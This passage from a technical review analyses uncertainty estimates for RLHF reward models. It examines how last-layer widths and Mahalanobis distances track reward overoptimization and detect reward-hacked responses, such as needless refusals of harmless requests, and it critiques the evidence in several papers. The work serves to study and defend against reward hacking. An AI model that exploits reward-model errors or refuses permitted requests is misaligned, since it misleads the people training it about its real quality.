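The two scales also need a common unit. Wang and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the same reference responses. If prompts have different offsets, a standard deviation across all prompts includes the variation between those offsets. With a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and 3 between their offsets, the pooled standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. Dividing by it shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt to less than a third of their original size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) avoids this in some experiments by dividing by the square root of the average variance within prompts.

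Equal standard deviations do not remove the selection effect described earlier, which makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward. If both rewards are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7 on the reference responses, a response three standard deviations above the mean in proxy reward has an expected error of 3 − 2.1 = 0.9, whatever its width. Predicting gold reward from proxy reward by linear regression removes this part of the error, here by multiplying the proxy by 0.7. For a similar purpose, Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxy so that its preference probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible on validation pairs.

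The experimenter should fix all these constants on held-out data before the policy drifts. Suppose average proxy reward then rises from 0 to 3 and average gold reward from 0 to 1. With fixed constants, the average signed error is 2. Recentring both scales on the new responses would reduce it to 0 and hide the error that the test is meant to detect.

### Measures of ranking

Some measures reward a width for putting responses in the right order, and others for stating the right size of error.

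| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely width and error follow a rising straight line | Curved relationships, and a few extreme responses can dominate it |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation between the ranks of widths and errors | How large the widths and errors are |
| Kendall correlation | Share of response pairs that width and error put in the same order, minus the share in opposite order | How large the differences are, so near-ties count fully |
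| AUROC | Probability that a random response with a large error has a greater width than a random one with a small error | How rare large errors are, and differences in size among them |
| Error-versus-rejection curve | Mean error of the remaining responses as those with the largest widths drop out | Whether the widths have the right scale |
| Coverage | Share of responses whose error is at most k times their width | Whether the widths distinguish between responses |
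| Standardised residuals | Signed error divided by width | Ranking, and very small widths can dominate them |

Spearman's coefficient is a standard measure of how well an uncertainty estimate ranks errors, according to *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025). For N responses without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(N(N² − 1)), where d is the difference between a response's rank by width and its rank by error. As *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes, the coefficient stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the widths, so the confidence radius b has no effect on it.

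Even a perfect width cannot rank errors perfectly. Suppose, as in the previous section, that each error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation proportional to the width. If one response has m times the width of another and their errors are independent, it has the larger absolute error with probability (2/π)·arctan(m). This probability is 70% for m = 2 and 87% for m = 5. Among pairs whose widths differ by a factor of two, a perfect width would therefore reach a Kendall correlation of only 0.41.

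AUROC requires a threshold for what counts as a large error. It also suits experiments with yes-or-no labels, such as GPT-4's labels for whether a response exploits the reward model. If large errors are rare, widths with a good AUROC can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of responses have large errors, and a cut-off on the width flags 80% of them along with 10% of the rest. Only about 7% of the flagged responses then have large errors.

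An error-versus-rejection curve plots the mean error of the remaining responses as a developer discards the most uncertain ones. If four responses have errors of 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 2.4, their mean error is 1.0. Discarding the two with the largest widths lowers the mean to 0.3 if the widths rank the errors correctly, and raises it to 1.7 if the ranking is reversed. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) compares such a curve with the one from a perfect ranking and uses the area between them as a score. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) points out that the area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the ranking. If every error were half as large, the area would halve even though the ranking stayed the same.

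### Measures of size

To measure coverage, the experimenter first needs to choose k, the multiplier applied to each width. One way is to compute the ratio of absolute error to width for 999 held-out responses and set k to the 900th smallest ratio. The error on a new response then has at least a 90% probability of being no more than k times its width, provided that the new response is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the responses is equally likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same condition for a different kind of interval. Policy drift breaks this condition because later responses come from a different distribution. Measuring coverage after drift shows how far it falls below 90%, if at all.

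Good average coverage doesn't show that widths predict errors, because even if every response had the same width, some value of k would cover 90% of the errors. Pan and colleagues distinguish this average, or marginal, coverage from conditional coverage, which must reach the target for each individual input. An experimenter can't check conditional coverage for every response, but can group responses by width and check the coverage of each group. Coverage of 99% in the narrowest group and 81% in the widest would mean that errors grow faster than widths.

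Standardised residuals give more detail. If the theory holds and the policy has not yet selected for overestimates, their mean is zero and their spread is the same at every width. During training, a positive mean would indicate that the policy has found overrated responses, and a growing spread would indicate that the widths increasingly understate the errors. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* uses a similar check that gives a single number, the normalised calibration error. It groups predictions by their stated uncertainty and compares each group's mean squared error with its mean squared uncertainty.

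Real reward models can be well calibrated even when their uncertainty estimates rank errors poorly. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that their ensemble's preference probabilities were well calibrated, but that disagreement between its members correlated only weakly with error on individual pairs. They measured this error as the KL divergence between the predicted label probabilities and those of a reward model used as the judge. This target depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so it avoids the problem of offsets.

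Some checks need only human labels. *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each of the two scores in a pair and counts how often the model prefers the wrong response even though the intervals don't overlap. It also measures how far observed preference rates fall outside the predicted bounds. Very wide intervals would score perfectly on both, so *RewardUQ* also gives credit for correct predictions whose intervals don't overlap. Its experiments use fixed benchmarks and don't include policy drift.

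### Correlation over training, within a checkpoint and within a prompt

A correlation also depends on which responses the experimenter pools. Consider a run with three checkpoints, each of which has four responses:

| Checkpoint | Widths | Errors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 or 2.1 | 1.4 or 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.9 or 3.1 | 2.4 or 2.6 | 0 |

At every checkpoint, each of the four combinations of width and error occurs once, so knowing a response's width doesn't help predict its error there. But across all 12 responses, the covariance of width and error is 0.667 and each has a variance of 0.677, which gives a Pearson correlation of 0.985. The Spearman correlation is 0.91.

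The checkpoint number alone has an even higher correlation with the error, 0.993, because it rises with training but lacks the irrelevant variation within checkpoints. Any quantity that grows steadily during training, such as the KL divergence or perhaps response length, could correlate about as well. A high pooled correlation is therefore weak evidence that the width contains information about individual responses.

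The pooled correlation can even have the wrong sign. If the larger width always came with the smaller error and the smaller width with the larger error, the correlation at each checkpoint would be −1, but the pooled correlation would still be 0.97. A penalty on the width would then push the policy towards responses with larger errors at every stage of training.

Pooling over prompts causes the same problem within a single checkpoint. Difficult prompts may have larger widths and larger errors than easy ones, even if widths don't predict which responses to a given prompt have larger errors. A penalty affects the policy by changing the order of responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the most relevant one for policy training.

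### A design that would answer the question

The best test would combine rank correlation within prompts with a check of coverage under drift:

1. Train at least five proxies, each with a new random seed and a fresh set of preference pairs, and draw the labels from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities.
2. Before policy training, collect responses from the initial policy to held-out prompts. Use them to align the scales and to choose a k that gives 90% coverage, then keep these constants fixed.
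3. Train a policy against each proxy without any penalty on the width. At ten levels of KL divergence, generate 64 responses to each of 500 further prompts and compute their widths and errors.
4. Calculate Spearman's coefficient within each prompt, for both absolute error and overestimates, and average it over prompts at each level of drift.
5. At each level, measure coverage with the original k, overall and in groups of responses with similar widths.

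A penalty in step 3 would push the policy toward responses with small widths, which could weaken the relationship the test is meant to measure. A second set of runs with the penalty could then show whether the relationship still holds when the policy is trained this way.

The number of proxies matters more than the number of responses. If width and error were unrelated, Spearman's coefficient for 64 independent responses would vary by about 0.13 by chance, and averaging over 500 prompts would reduce this to less than 0.01. But the same error in a proxy's weights affects all its scores, so a thousand more prompts can't show how another proxy would behave. Training several proxies on the same preference pairs with different seeds would not be enough, because they would share the same label noise. To calculate margins of error, an experimenter can resample both prompts and seeds, as Modrzejewski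 and Radzikowski do in one of their experiments.

The test uses 1.6 million responses. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12.5 million responses with their fairly small models. At that rate, this part of the test would take about 90 GPU-hours, not counting the time to train the proxies and policies.

Drift could lower coverage without changing the rank correlation. Suppose drift doubles the typical error at every width and errors are normally distributed around zero. The rank correlation would stay the same, but coverage would fall from 90% to 59%. The width would still help choose between responses, but a confidence radius set before the drift would be half as large as needed for 90% coverage.

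## Experiments with a simulated gold reward

Zhang and colleagues tested the width by training policies against a proxy reward model until its scores diverged from those of a larger gold model. On both datasets, the width and the gap between the two rewards rose together during training. This result does not show whether responses with larger widths have larger errors at any given stage of training.

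### The training runs

The data came from two public sets of human preferences, Anthropic's HH dialogues and TL;DR, an OpenAI dataset with pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Zhang and colleagues randomly split each set into two halves, one for reward models and one for policy training, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters on the first half. It started from Vicuna-13B for HH and from LLaMA-13B for TL;DR.
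2. The gold model relabelled the same pairs. They drew each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability and also mislabelled 30% of the pairs.
3. They trained a proxy on the new labels, starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.
4. They trained a policy of the same size against the proxy for 1,500 PPO steps with a batch size of 64. They set the KL penalty to zero to provoke the most severe overoptimization.
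5. Every 10 steps they logged the policy's responses and computed their gold reward, proxy reward and uncertainty.

The proxies agreed with 69% of the validation labels on HH and 76% on TL;DR. If 30% of the validation labels had been wrong too, even the gold model could have agreed with only about 70% of them, so the TL;DR validation labels were probably cleaner than the training labels. The HH proxy may therefore have misjudged many pairs before the policy drifted.

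The gold model and the proxy were trained on the same prompts and responses, with different labels, so a policy that drifts away from the proxy's training data also drifts away from the gold model's. The gold scores are therefore probably least reliable as a guide to human judgement when the widths are largest.

The policies drifted a long way. The plots of these runs extend to a KL divergence of 200, compared with about 150 for Coste and colleagues' PPO runs.

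### Correlations with the reward gap

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the disagreement within two ensembles. One consisted of three 7-billion-parameter reward models, and the other of three 3-billion-parameter models, whose combined size is close to that of one 7-billion-parameter proxy. The published version of the paper gives these Pearson correlations with the gap between proxy and gold reward:

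| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptical width | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The width also generally rose over training steps once the two rewards had begun to diverge. On TL;DR, disagreement among the small models tended to fall as the gap grew. Adding two more small models did not make their disagreement rise consistently, and the researchers suggest that the size of the reward models may matter more than their number.

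The difference between 0.984 and 0.980 on HH is too small to mean anything. The paper defines ensemble disagreement as a variance, while the width is on the scale of a standard deviation. If an ensemble's standard deviation rose evenly to three times its initial value and tracked the error perfectly, its variance would still have a correlation of only 0.992 with the error, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. On TL;DR, the width's lead over the large ensemble is too large for this effect to explain.

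The comparison puts the small ensemble at a disadvantage, even though the total number of parameters is similar. The reward gap measures the error of the 7-billion-parameter proxy, and 1,500 training steps had moved the policy toward responses that this particular proxy overrates. The three smaller models can all give such a response a similar, mediocre score. Their disagreement would then be low, which is correct for their own average score, but the proxy's error would be large. The small models also came from a different pretraining run, OpenLLaMA, because Meta had released no LLaMA model of that size. Their poor result could therefore be due to their size, their pretraining or their use to predict another model's errors.

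Very small ensembles also give noisy variance estimates for single responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K scores as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 100% for three. Averaging over many responses can remove much of this error, so the noise is unlikely to explain a correlation of −0.594 over a whole run.

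Zhang and colleagues removed the mismatch in a further experiment by using 3-billion-parameter models for the policy, the proxy and the ensemble members, with the same gold model as before. The width again rose with the reward gap on both datasets, which shows that the trend does not depend on the 7-billion-parameter proxy. But they give no correlations for these runs and do not discuss how the ensemble performed, so the comparison at equal model size relies on the 7-billion-parameter ensemble in the table.

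### The Gaussian-process variant

A Gaussian process estimates a function at new points from its values at known points, and gives a variance with each estimate. Zhang and colleagues applied one to the same last-layer features. A kernel function k measures how similar two feature vectors are, and the variance at a response with features e is

k(e, e) − k(e, Φ)[K + σ²I]⁻¹k(Φ, e).

Φ contains the features of the training responses, K contains their similarities to one another, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the variance before any training data is used. The second is the reduction in variance from training responses that resemble the new one.

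With the linear kernel k(e, e′) = eᵀe′, this expression works out to σ² times the squared elliptical width, with λ = σ². It would rank responses exactly as the width does if both used the same training responses. The more common choice, which the paper describes, is the radial basis function kernel:

k(e, e′) = exp(−‖e − e′‖²/(2l²)).

The length scale l sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the experiments, the Gaussian process used only 2,000 randomly chosen training points, whereas the design matrix included every response in the preference data.

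On HH the Gaussian process behaved much like the width, but on TL;DR it did worse. In the first preprint version, Zhang and colleagues presented both methods in the main text and observed that the Gaussian process's uncertainty tended to level off after about 500 steps on TL;DR, while the width kept rising with the reward gap. In the second version they moved the Gaussian process to an appendix and objected instead that its uncertainty rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward were still similar, whereas the width did not. The published version repeats this account. The two accounts could both describe a single curve that rises before the gap opens and flattens while the gap widens.

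The radial basis function kernel would explain the plateau, because it limits the variance to a fixed maximum. With one training point and no noise, the variance at distance D is 1 − exp(−D²/l²), which is 0.63 at one length scale, 0.98 at two and 0.9999 at three. Once the policy's responses are a few length scales from all the training points, further drift hardly changes the variance. The elliptical width has no maximum, since it grows in proportion to the length of the feature vector.

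A correlation over the whole run can hide this kind of failure. Suppose the gap is zero for the first third of training and then rises linearly, while the uncertainty rises during the first third and then stays constant. The uncertainty never changes while the gap is growing, yet the two have a Pearson correlation of 0.58.

### Averages or single responses

Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlations from their plots of uncertainty against reward gap. They do not state whether each point is a single response, the average of a logged batch or a bin of responses with similar gaps. The size of the correlations suggests that the points are averages. Under the normal model of errors described earlier, averages easily produce correlations this large, but single responses would do so only if nearly all their errors shared one direction in feature space.

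If the points are averages, it also matters whether the absolute value was taken before or after averaging. The first preprint version defines the gap as the absolute difference between gold and proxy reward for a response. Two responses with errors of +2 and −2 have a mean absolute error of 2, but the difference between their mean proxy reward and mean gold reward is 0. A plot of the difference between means would show only how far the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward on average, which is useful for deciding when to stop training but does not measure the size of the errors on individual responses.

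### Could drift alone produce the trend?

The widths and errors in these runs both grew during training, which can by itself produce a high pooled correlation. If two otherwise unrelated quantities both rise linearly over training, and each has random noise with a standard deviation of 4% of its total rise, their correlation is about 0.98. With 2% noise, it is about 0.995.

A partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that a third variable explains, would help to measure this effect. The ordinary correlation between width and reward gap is 0.984. If the step number has a correlation of 0.99 with both, the partial correlation is only 0.20. If the step number has a correlation of 0.97 with both, the partial correlation is 0.73. Zhang and colleagues do not report how closely the gap follows the step number or the KL divergence, so the published coefficients fit either case.

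Two observations count against the simplest version of this explanation. The small ensemble's disagreement fell on TL;DR while the policy drifted, so an uncertainty estimate does not have to rise during training. On the same dataset, the width's rise also coincided with the growing gap between the two rewards. The width stayed low between steps 100 and 500, when the rewards were still close, rather than growing steadily with the step number.

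KL divergence might have passed that test too. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did for Gao and colleagues, it would have reached only a ninth of its final value by step 500 of 1,500. To show that the width adds information, an experiment would have to compare it with KL divergence at each checkpoint, or correlate the change in width from one checkpoint to the next with the change in the gap.

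The number of independent observations is also much smaller than it appears. Logging every 10 steps gives about 150 checkpoints per run, but neighbouring checkpoints come from almost the same policy. The setup describes one proxy per dataset, and the published correlations have no margins of error, so we can't tell how much they would change with a new proxy.

### Rescaled widths

In a footnote to the first preprint version, Zhang and colleagues explain that they rescaled each method's uncertainties to lie between 0 and 1, because the methods have different scales. This does not affect the correlations, but it removes the information needed to judge calibration, as this example shows:

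| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward error | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Widths in case A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Widths in case B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Rescaled widths, both cases | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The width correlates perfectly with the error in both cases. In case A the error is always five times the width, so a confidence radius of 5 that a developer chose early in training remains correct. In case B the same radius allows an error of only 1.1 at the end, when the actual error is 3.

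The distinction matters for methods that use the size of the uncertainty directly. Hahami and colleagues show that if the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a cautious policy should maximise μ − σ²/(2β) instead of μ. They derive this by letting an adversary choose a worse reward distribution, with a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original. For simplicity, they set the penalty's coefficient to the policy's own KL coefficient, β. With β = 0.05 and σ = 0.4, the deduction is 1.6 points. If the true σ is 0.8, it should be 6.4 points. They point out that calibration is essential when β fixes the size of the deduction, whereas a freely tuned coefficient can compensate for some miscalibration.

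Rescaling also hides how much the widths rose, and a very small rise would have a trivial explanation. The squared width can be written as

U² = r²/(φᵀM_Dφ) + remainder,

where r is the proxy reward and φ the fitted weights. The remainder comes from feature components that have no effect on the proxy reward. PPO increases r, so it pushes up the first term even if nothing else about the responses changes. If λ is small, φᵀM_Dφ is the sum of the squared proxy rewards in the training data. With 4,096 features, a response whose reward is five times the typical training reward gains only about 0.3% in width this way. If the widths doubled during training, this effect would be negligible. If they rose by less than 1%, it could explain a substantial part of the trend. Both cases look the same on a scale from 0 to 1.

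### Unaligned reward scales

Zhang and colleagues do not mention aligning the proxy and gold scales before subtracting them. Alignment matters more than usual here because their label noise shrinks the reward differences that the proxy learns. With 30% of labels flipped, a small difference in gold reward becomes only 0.4 times as large in the proxy reward. If the policy then improves by one point of gold reward, the proxy reward rises by about 0.4. If the two scores started equal, their absolute difference is now about 0.6 points, even though the proxy has not overrated any response.

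Some of the gap measured early in training could therefore be an artefact of the scales. But the scales can't explain the later part of the runs, when proxy reward kept rising while gold reward fell.

### Policies trained with a width penalty

In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested whether using the width improves the final policy. They trained reward models on the original human labels and ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05. One variant reduced each response's reward by a penalty based on its width. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses twice, with their order swapped, and three human annotators decided the cases in which its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie.

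On HH, the policy with the penalty won 67 of 200 comparisons against plain PPO (33.5%) and lost 54 (27.0%). If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 28% of the time. On TL;DR, the policy with the penalty won 50 of 100 comparisons and lost 30, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The first version of the preprint reported 70.3% wins and 26.7% losses for the same TL;DR comparison.

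These runs had no gold reward, so they do not directly measure reward error. A width penalty can also improve a policy without identifying any errors. Suppose the penalty on every response equalled a fifth of its proxy reward. The policy would then maximise 0.8r minus β times the KL divergence, which is the same as keeping the full reward and raising β from 0.05 to 0.0625. It would drift less and might give better answers, even though the penalty contained no information beyond the reward.

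The penalty could also help through a single surface feature, such as length. If long responses had larger widths and the proxy overrated length, the penalty would improve the policy by shortening responses, even if width and error were unrelated among responses of the same length.

The paper's main method, AdvPO, uses the same matrix M_D, but it finds the plausible weights that are worst for the policy's average response instead of penalising each response separately. It also compares the policy with a set of good reference responses. AdvPO beat plain PPO by 75% to 18% on TL;DR. Without the reference responses, it beat PPO by only 45% to 39% in the first preprint version, and lost to the full method by 74% to 17%. The uncertainty-based policies all used the same kind of width, so the differences between them come from how the method used it and from the references.

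The choice of checkpoint may also have contributed. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which can favour overoptimized policies. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuous increase in uncertainty. In the simulation, AdvPO kept gold reward high and the average width stable. AdvPO's objective discourages large widths, so the stable width is not independent evidence.

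### Later work on last-layer uncertainty

The closest later experiment is in *RewardUQ*, which computed the width from feature differences on frozen language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It used training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 preference pairs and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs for evaluating reward models.

Its main score sets confident correct preferences against confident wrong ones, where "confident" means that the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. If a is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly, the score is

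C/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W/((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where C and W are the shares of all pairs that it ranks confidently and correctly, and confidently but wrongly. For example, a model might rank 80% of pairs correctly, with 40% of all pairs both correct and confident and 4% wrong but confident. Its score would be 0.476 − 0.111 = 0.365.

The last-layer width achieved the highest score in most settings, though not when UltraFeedback was the training set. It did much better on features from models already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs than on features from general-purpose language models. This fits the theory, which takes the features as given. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the features came from reward models fine-tuned on far fewer pairs, which had heavy label noise.

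For the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examines most closely, predicted preference probabilities missed the observed rates by less than 0.1 on average, and the observed rates fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.01. The researchers had chosen settings partly for good calibration on validation data. More importantly, a benchmark of labelled pairs can't measure how many points a score is off, only whether a confident preference is wrong. The researchers also left out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning.

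*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses last-layer uncertainty for a different purpose, to choose which comparisons people should label next. It computes the uncertainty for a final layer of about 512 weights on a frozen language model. If a width is too large, the new labels correct it, as in bandit problems.

Hahami and colleagues recommend a Bayesian last layer because it gives a normal distribution for the reward after a single pass through the network, which suits their formula for the deduction. They add that the variance helps only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty, but their argument is theoretical and they do not test whether it does. Pan and colleagues train policies with an uncertainty-aware reward model, but they measure uncertainty by the width of an interval between predicted quantiles of the reward, which does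 not depend on how well the preference data covered the feature space. Of these works, only Zhang and colleagues' experiments directly compare last-layer widths with a gold reward as the policy drifts.

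## Experiments that use distance to detect reward-hacked responses

Zhang and colleagues compared the width with reward errors over whole training runs. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead examined whether single reward-hacked responses, meaning ones that exploit errors in a reward model, lie far from ordinary responses in feature space. Hacked responses did lie far away in a reward model with a specially compressed feature layer, but in an ordinary reward model, outlying responses were not reliably hacked. The elliptical width uses ordinary features, so a large width may not reliably indicate hacking either, though the evidence for this is a picture without any numbers.

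### A reward model with an information bottleneck

Some properties of a response, such as its length, often accompany good answers without making them good, and an ordinary reward model can learn to reward them. Miao and colleagues' reward model, InfoRM, has a narrow layer between the language model and the score. Training penalises the amount of information about the response that passes through this layer, so that mainly what helps to predict preferences remains. A score takes three steps:

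1. From the prompt and response, the network computes K means m_k and K standard deviations s_k. K was 128 or 256.
2. It draws each of K latent features at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. A small neural network turns the latent features into a reward.

For each preference pair, training maximises

log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) − β(KL_c + KL_r), with KL = ½ Σ (m_k² + s_k² − log s_k² − 1).

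The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The KL terms, one for each response, measure how far the latent features are from pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β sets the strength of the compression. A β of 0.1 worked best. At that value, a feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.23 to the loss for that response. For comparison, a reward model that guesses at random has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 per pair. If a feature does little to predict preferences, its KL penalty is larger than the reduction in Bradley-Terry loss it provides, so training turns it into noise.

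### Distances of hacked responses

Miao and colleagues use the latent features of each response to compute its classical Mahalanobis distance D. They compute the mean μ and covariance Σ from the responses of the supervised model, which is the policy before reinforcement learning. D therefore measures how far a single response has drifted from the initial policy, relative to how much the initial responses vary in each direction.

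The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and prompts from fifteen datasets, including harmful requests and questions with false premises. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Miao and colleagues report that, for all four models and fifteen datasets, hacked responses had much larger distances than the policy's other responses, which stayed close to those of the supervised model. They show this with histograms and give no AUROC or correlation.

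On AlpacaFarm prompts with Llama2, the Euclidean distances of hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily, and the cosine distances were near zero for almost all responses. Only the Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups, so the hacked responses must have differed mainly in directions in which the supervised model's responses hardly varied. Like the Mahalanobis distance, the elliptical width gives extra weight to directions with little variation in its reference data.

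Many of the hacked responses came from policies trained against an ordinary reward model. The bottleneck model was not used in that training, so nothing pushed the policies toward responses that it would represent as normal. Detection is harder with the elliptical width, because it is computed from the features of the same reward model that the policy is exploiting.

The labels agree well with human judgement. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, two annotators checked 200 AlpacaFarm responses and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. GPT-4 had trouble recognising hacked summaries, so the researchers labelled those with the bottleneck model itself. Its labels matched the annotators' on 95% of 200 cases, which is the most direct measure of how well its outliers match human labels. But overall agreement can hide errors on a rare class. If only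 20 of the 200 summaries were hacked, a method that never flagged anything would reach 90%. The summary labels also aren't independent evidence for the bottleneck model, because they come from it.

### The share of outliers

To follow hacking during training, Miao and colleagues turn the distances into a single number, the Mahalanobis outlier probability:

1. Compute the squared distance D² of each of the policy's responses.
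2. Find its p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable with as many degrees of freedom as there are features exceeds D².
3. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01.

If the supervised model's features are normally distributed, D² follows the chi-squared distribution and about 1% of its own responses fall below the threshold. With 128 features, the average D² is 128 and the threshold is 168. In terms of D, a typical response has a distance of about 11.3 and an outlier only needs 13.0. With so little room between them, modest changes have large effects:

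| Change in the policy's features | Share of outliers |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Variance 15% larger in every direction | 13% |
| Variance 30% larger | 45% |
| Variance 50% larger | 84% |

During training against an ordinary reward model, the measured share stayed low, then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues interpret the rise as the onset of reward hacking. The table shows that a smooth drift could produce a similar jump, because the distances all cross the threshold at about the same time.

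The Gaussian assumption matters for the same reason. Suppose half of the supervised model's responses have 20% more variance than average and the other half 20% less. The overall covariance is unchanged, but about 11% of ordinary responses now count as outliers. Miao and colleagues enforce approximate normality with a filter that keeps only samples within a high-probability ellipsoid. On normal data with 128 features, dropping the most distant 10% of samples shrinks the variances by less than 3%. But if the data has heavy tails, the filter removes unusual but legitimate responses from the reference set, which makes similar responses from the policy more likely to count as hacked.

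They also apply what they call a locality-preserving mapping to the features, to make hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. An invertible linear mapping would leave D unchanged, because the covariance matrix changes along with the features, so this mapping must drop dimensions or distort the space nonlinearly. Either could be sensible, but the outlier share is then measured on the mapped features, and part of the separation may come from the mapping instead of the reward model.

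In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an earlier measure that avoided the Gaussian assumption. They grouped the policy's responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the supervised model, and added up these distances weighted by cluster size. In one run, this sum jumped between steps 600 and 700. They proposed stopping training when a change in the sum exceeds ten times the average of all previous changes. In the 2025 paper, stopping early based on the outlier share gave better policies than a KL penalty with the same ordinary reward model. This is evidence that the outlier share rises at a useful time, but it doesn't show that reward-hacked responses cause the rise.

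### The distance as a penalty

Miao and colleagues also subtract γD from the reward during policy training, where γ is a tuning parameter. With Llama2 and the bottleneck reward model, GPT-4 preferred the policy with this penalty in 39.2% of comparisons on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts and the policy without it in 16.3%. On the helpfulness prompts the difference was small, at 28.2% to 24.2%. GPT-4 also preferred the policy with the distance penalty to one with a KL penalty, by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness and 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness.

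They justify the penalty with the confidence bound that underlies the elliptical width, citing Zhang and colleagues among others. They assume that the reward is linear in the features and that both responses in each preference pair are drawn independently from the supervised model. If q is the difference between the two feature vectors, the sum of qqᵀ over N pairs is then about 2NΣ, where Σ is the feature covariance. The width of e − μ, computed from this sum, is therefore D/√(2N). Under these assumptions, the Mahalanobis distance D and this width rank responses identically if both are centred on μ.

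These assumptions are doubtful in practice. Two responses to the same prompt share whatever the features encode about the prompt. If 90% of the variance along some direction comes from the prompt, feature differences have a tenth of the variance that independence would imply, and D/√(2N) understates the width in that direction by a factor of about 3. The preference data also came from Anthropic's models rather than from the supervised model. The bottleneck model computes its reward from the latent features with a small neural network, which may not be linear.

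An ordinary reward model fits the linearity assumption better because its last layer is linear by construction. The derivation uses the bottleneck only to argue that the features have a mean of about zero, which is unnecessary because taking differences removes the mean. The theory therefore gives no reason for distance to work only with a bottleneck.

### Outliers in an ordinary reward model

Miao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it does. They plotted responses from before and after policy training in the feature spaces of both reward models and marked the hacked ones. In the bottleneck model, the outliers were consistently hacked responses. In the ordinary model, the responses were more scattered, and some groups of outliers were not hacked. They call the link between outliers and hacking unique to the bottleneck features, and apply their penalty and outlier measure only to those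 features. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the 2024 measure as a way to flag latent outliers as early indicators of reward hacking, which could be read as applying to any reward model.

There is little evidence for the restriction. The 2024 paper mentions "weak correlations" in ordinary reward models, but neither its appendix nor the 2025 paper's gives a correlation, an AUROC or a distribution of distances for these models. Both rely on t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. It doesn't preserve larger distances, so a point can look isolated in the plot without having a large Mahalanobis distance, or have a large one despite appearing in the middle of a cluster.

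Miao and colleagues' results show that plots and distances can disagree. On AlpacaFarm with Llama2, hacked responses stood apart in the t-SNE plot of the bottleneck features, but their Euclidean distances from the supervised responses overlapped heavily with those of normal responses. A plot also can't show whether the reverse is true in the ordinary model. Hacked responses there might look scattered and still have large Mahalanobis distances, because that distance magnifies small deviations in directions with little variance.

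### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong scores

Research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data, helps explain why the two feature spaces might differ. In 2018, Lee and colleagues introduced a method based on the Mahalanobis distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the method as fitting a normal distribution to the last-layer features of each class. According to *ReMaD* (2026), the method assumes that a trained classifier gathers the examples of each class into a cluster, and it uses one covariance matrix for all clusters. It treats an input far from every cluster centre as unfamiliar.

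The distance works best for inputs that differ greatly from the training data in meaning and style. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the distance often fails for inputs that resemble the training data and lie near the boundary between classes. Endless repetition and refusals of harmless requests are large changes in style, so Miao and colleagues' labels may select the hacked responses that are easiest to detect. A fluent answer with one invented fact would be harder to detect.

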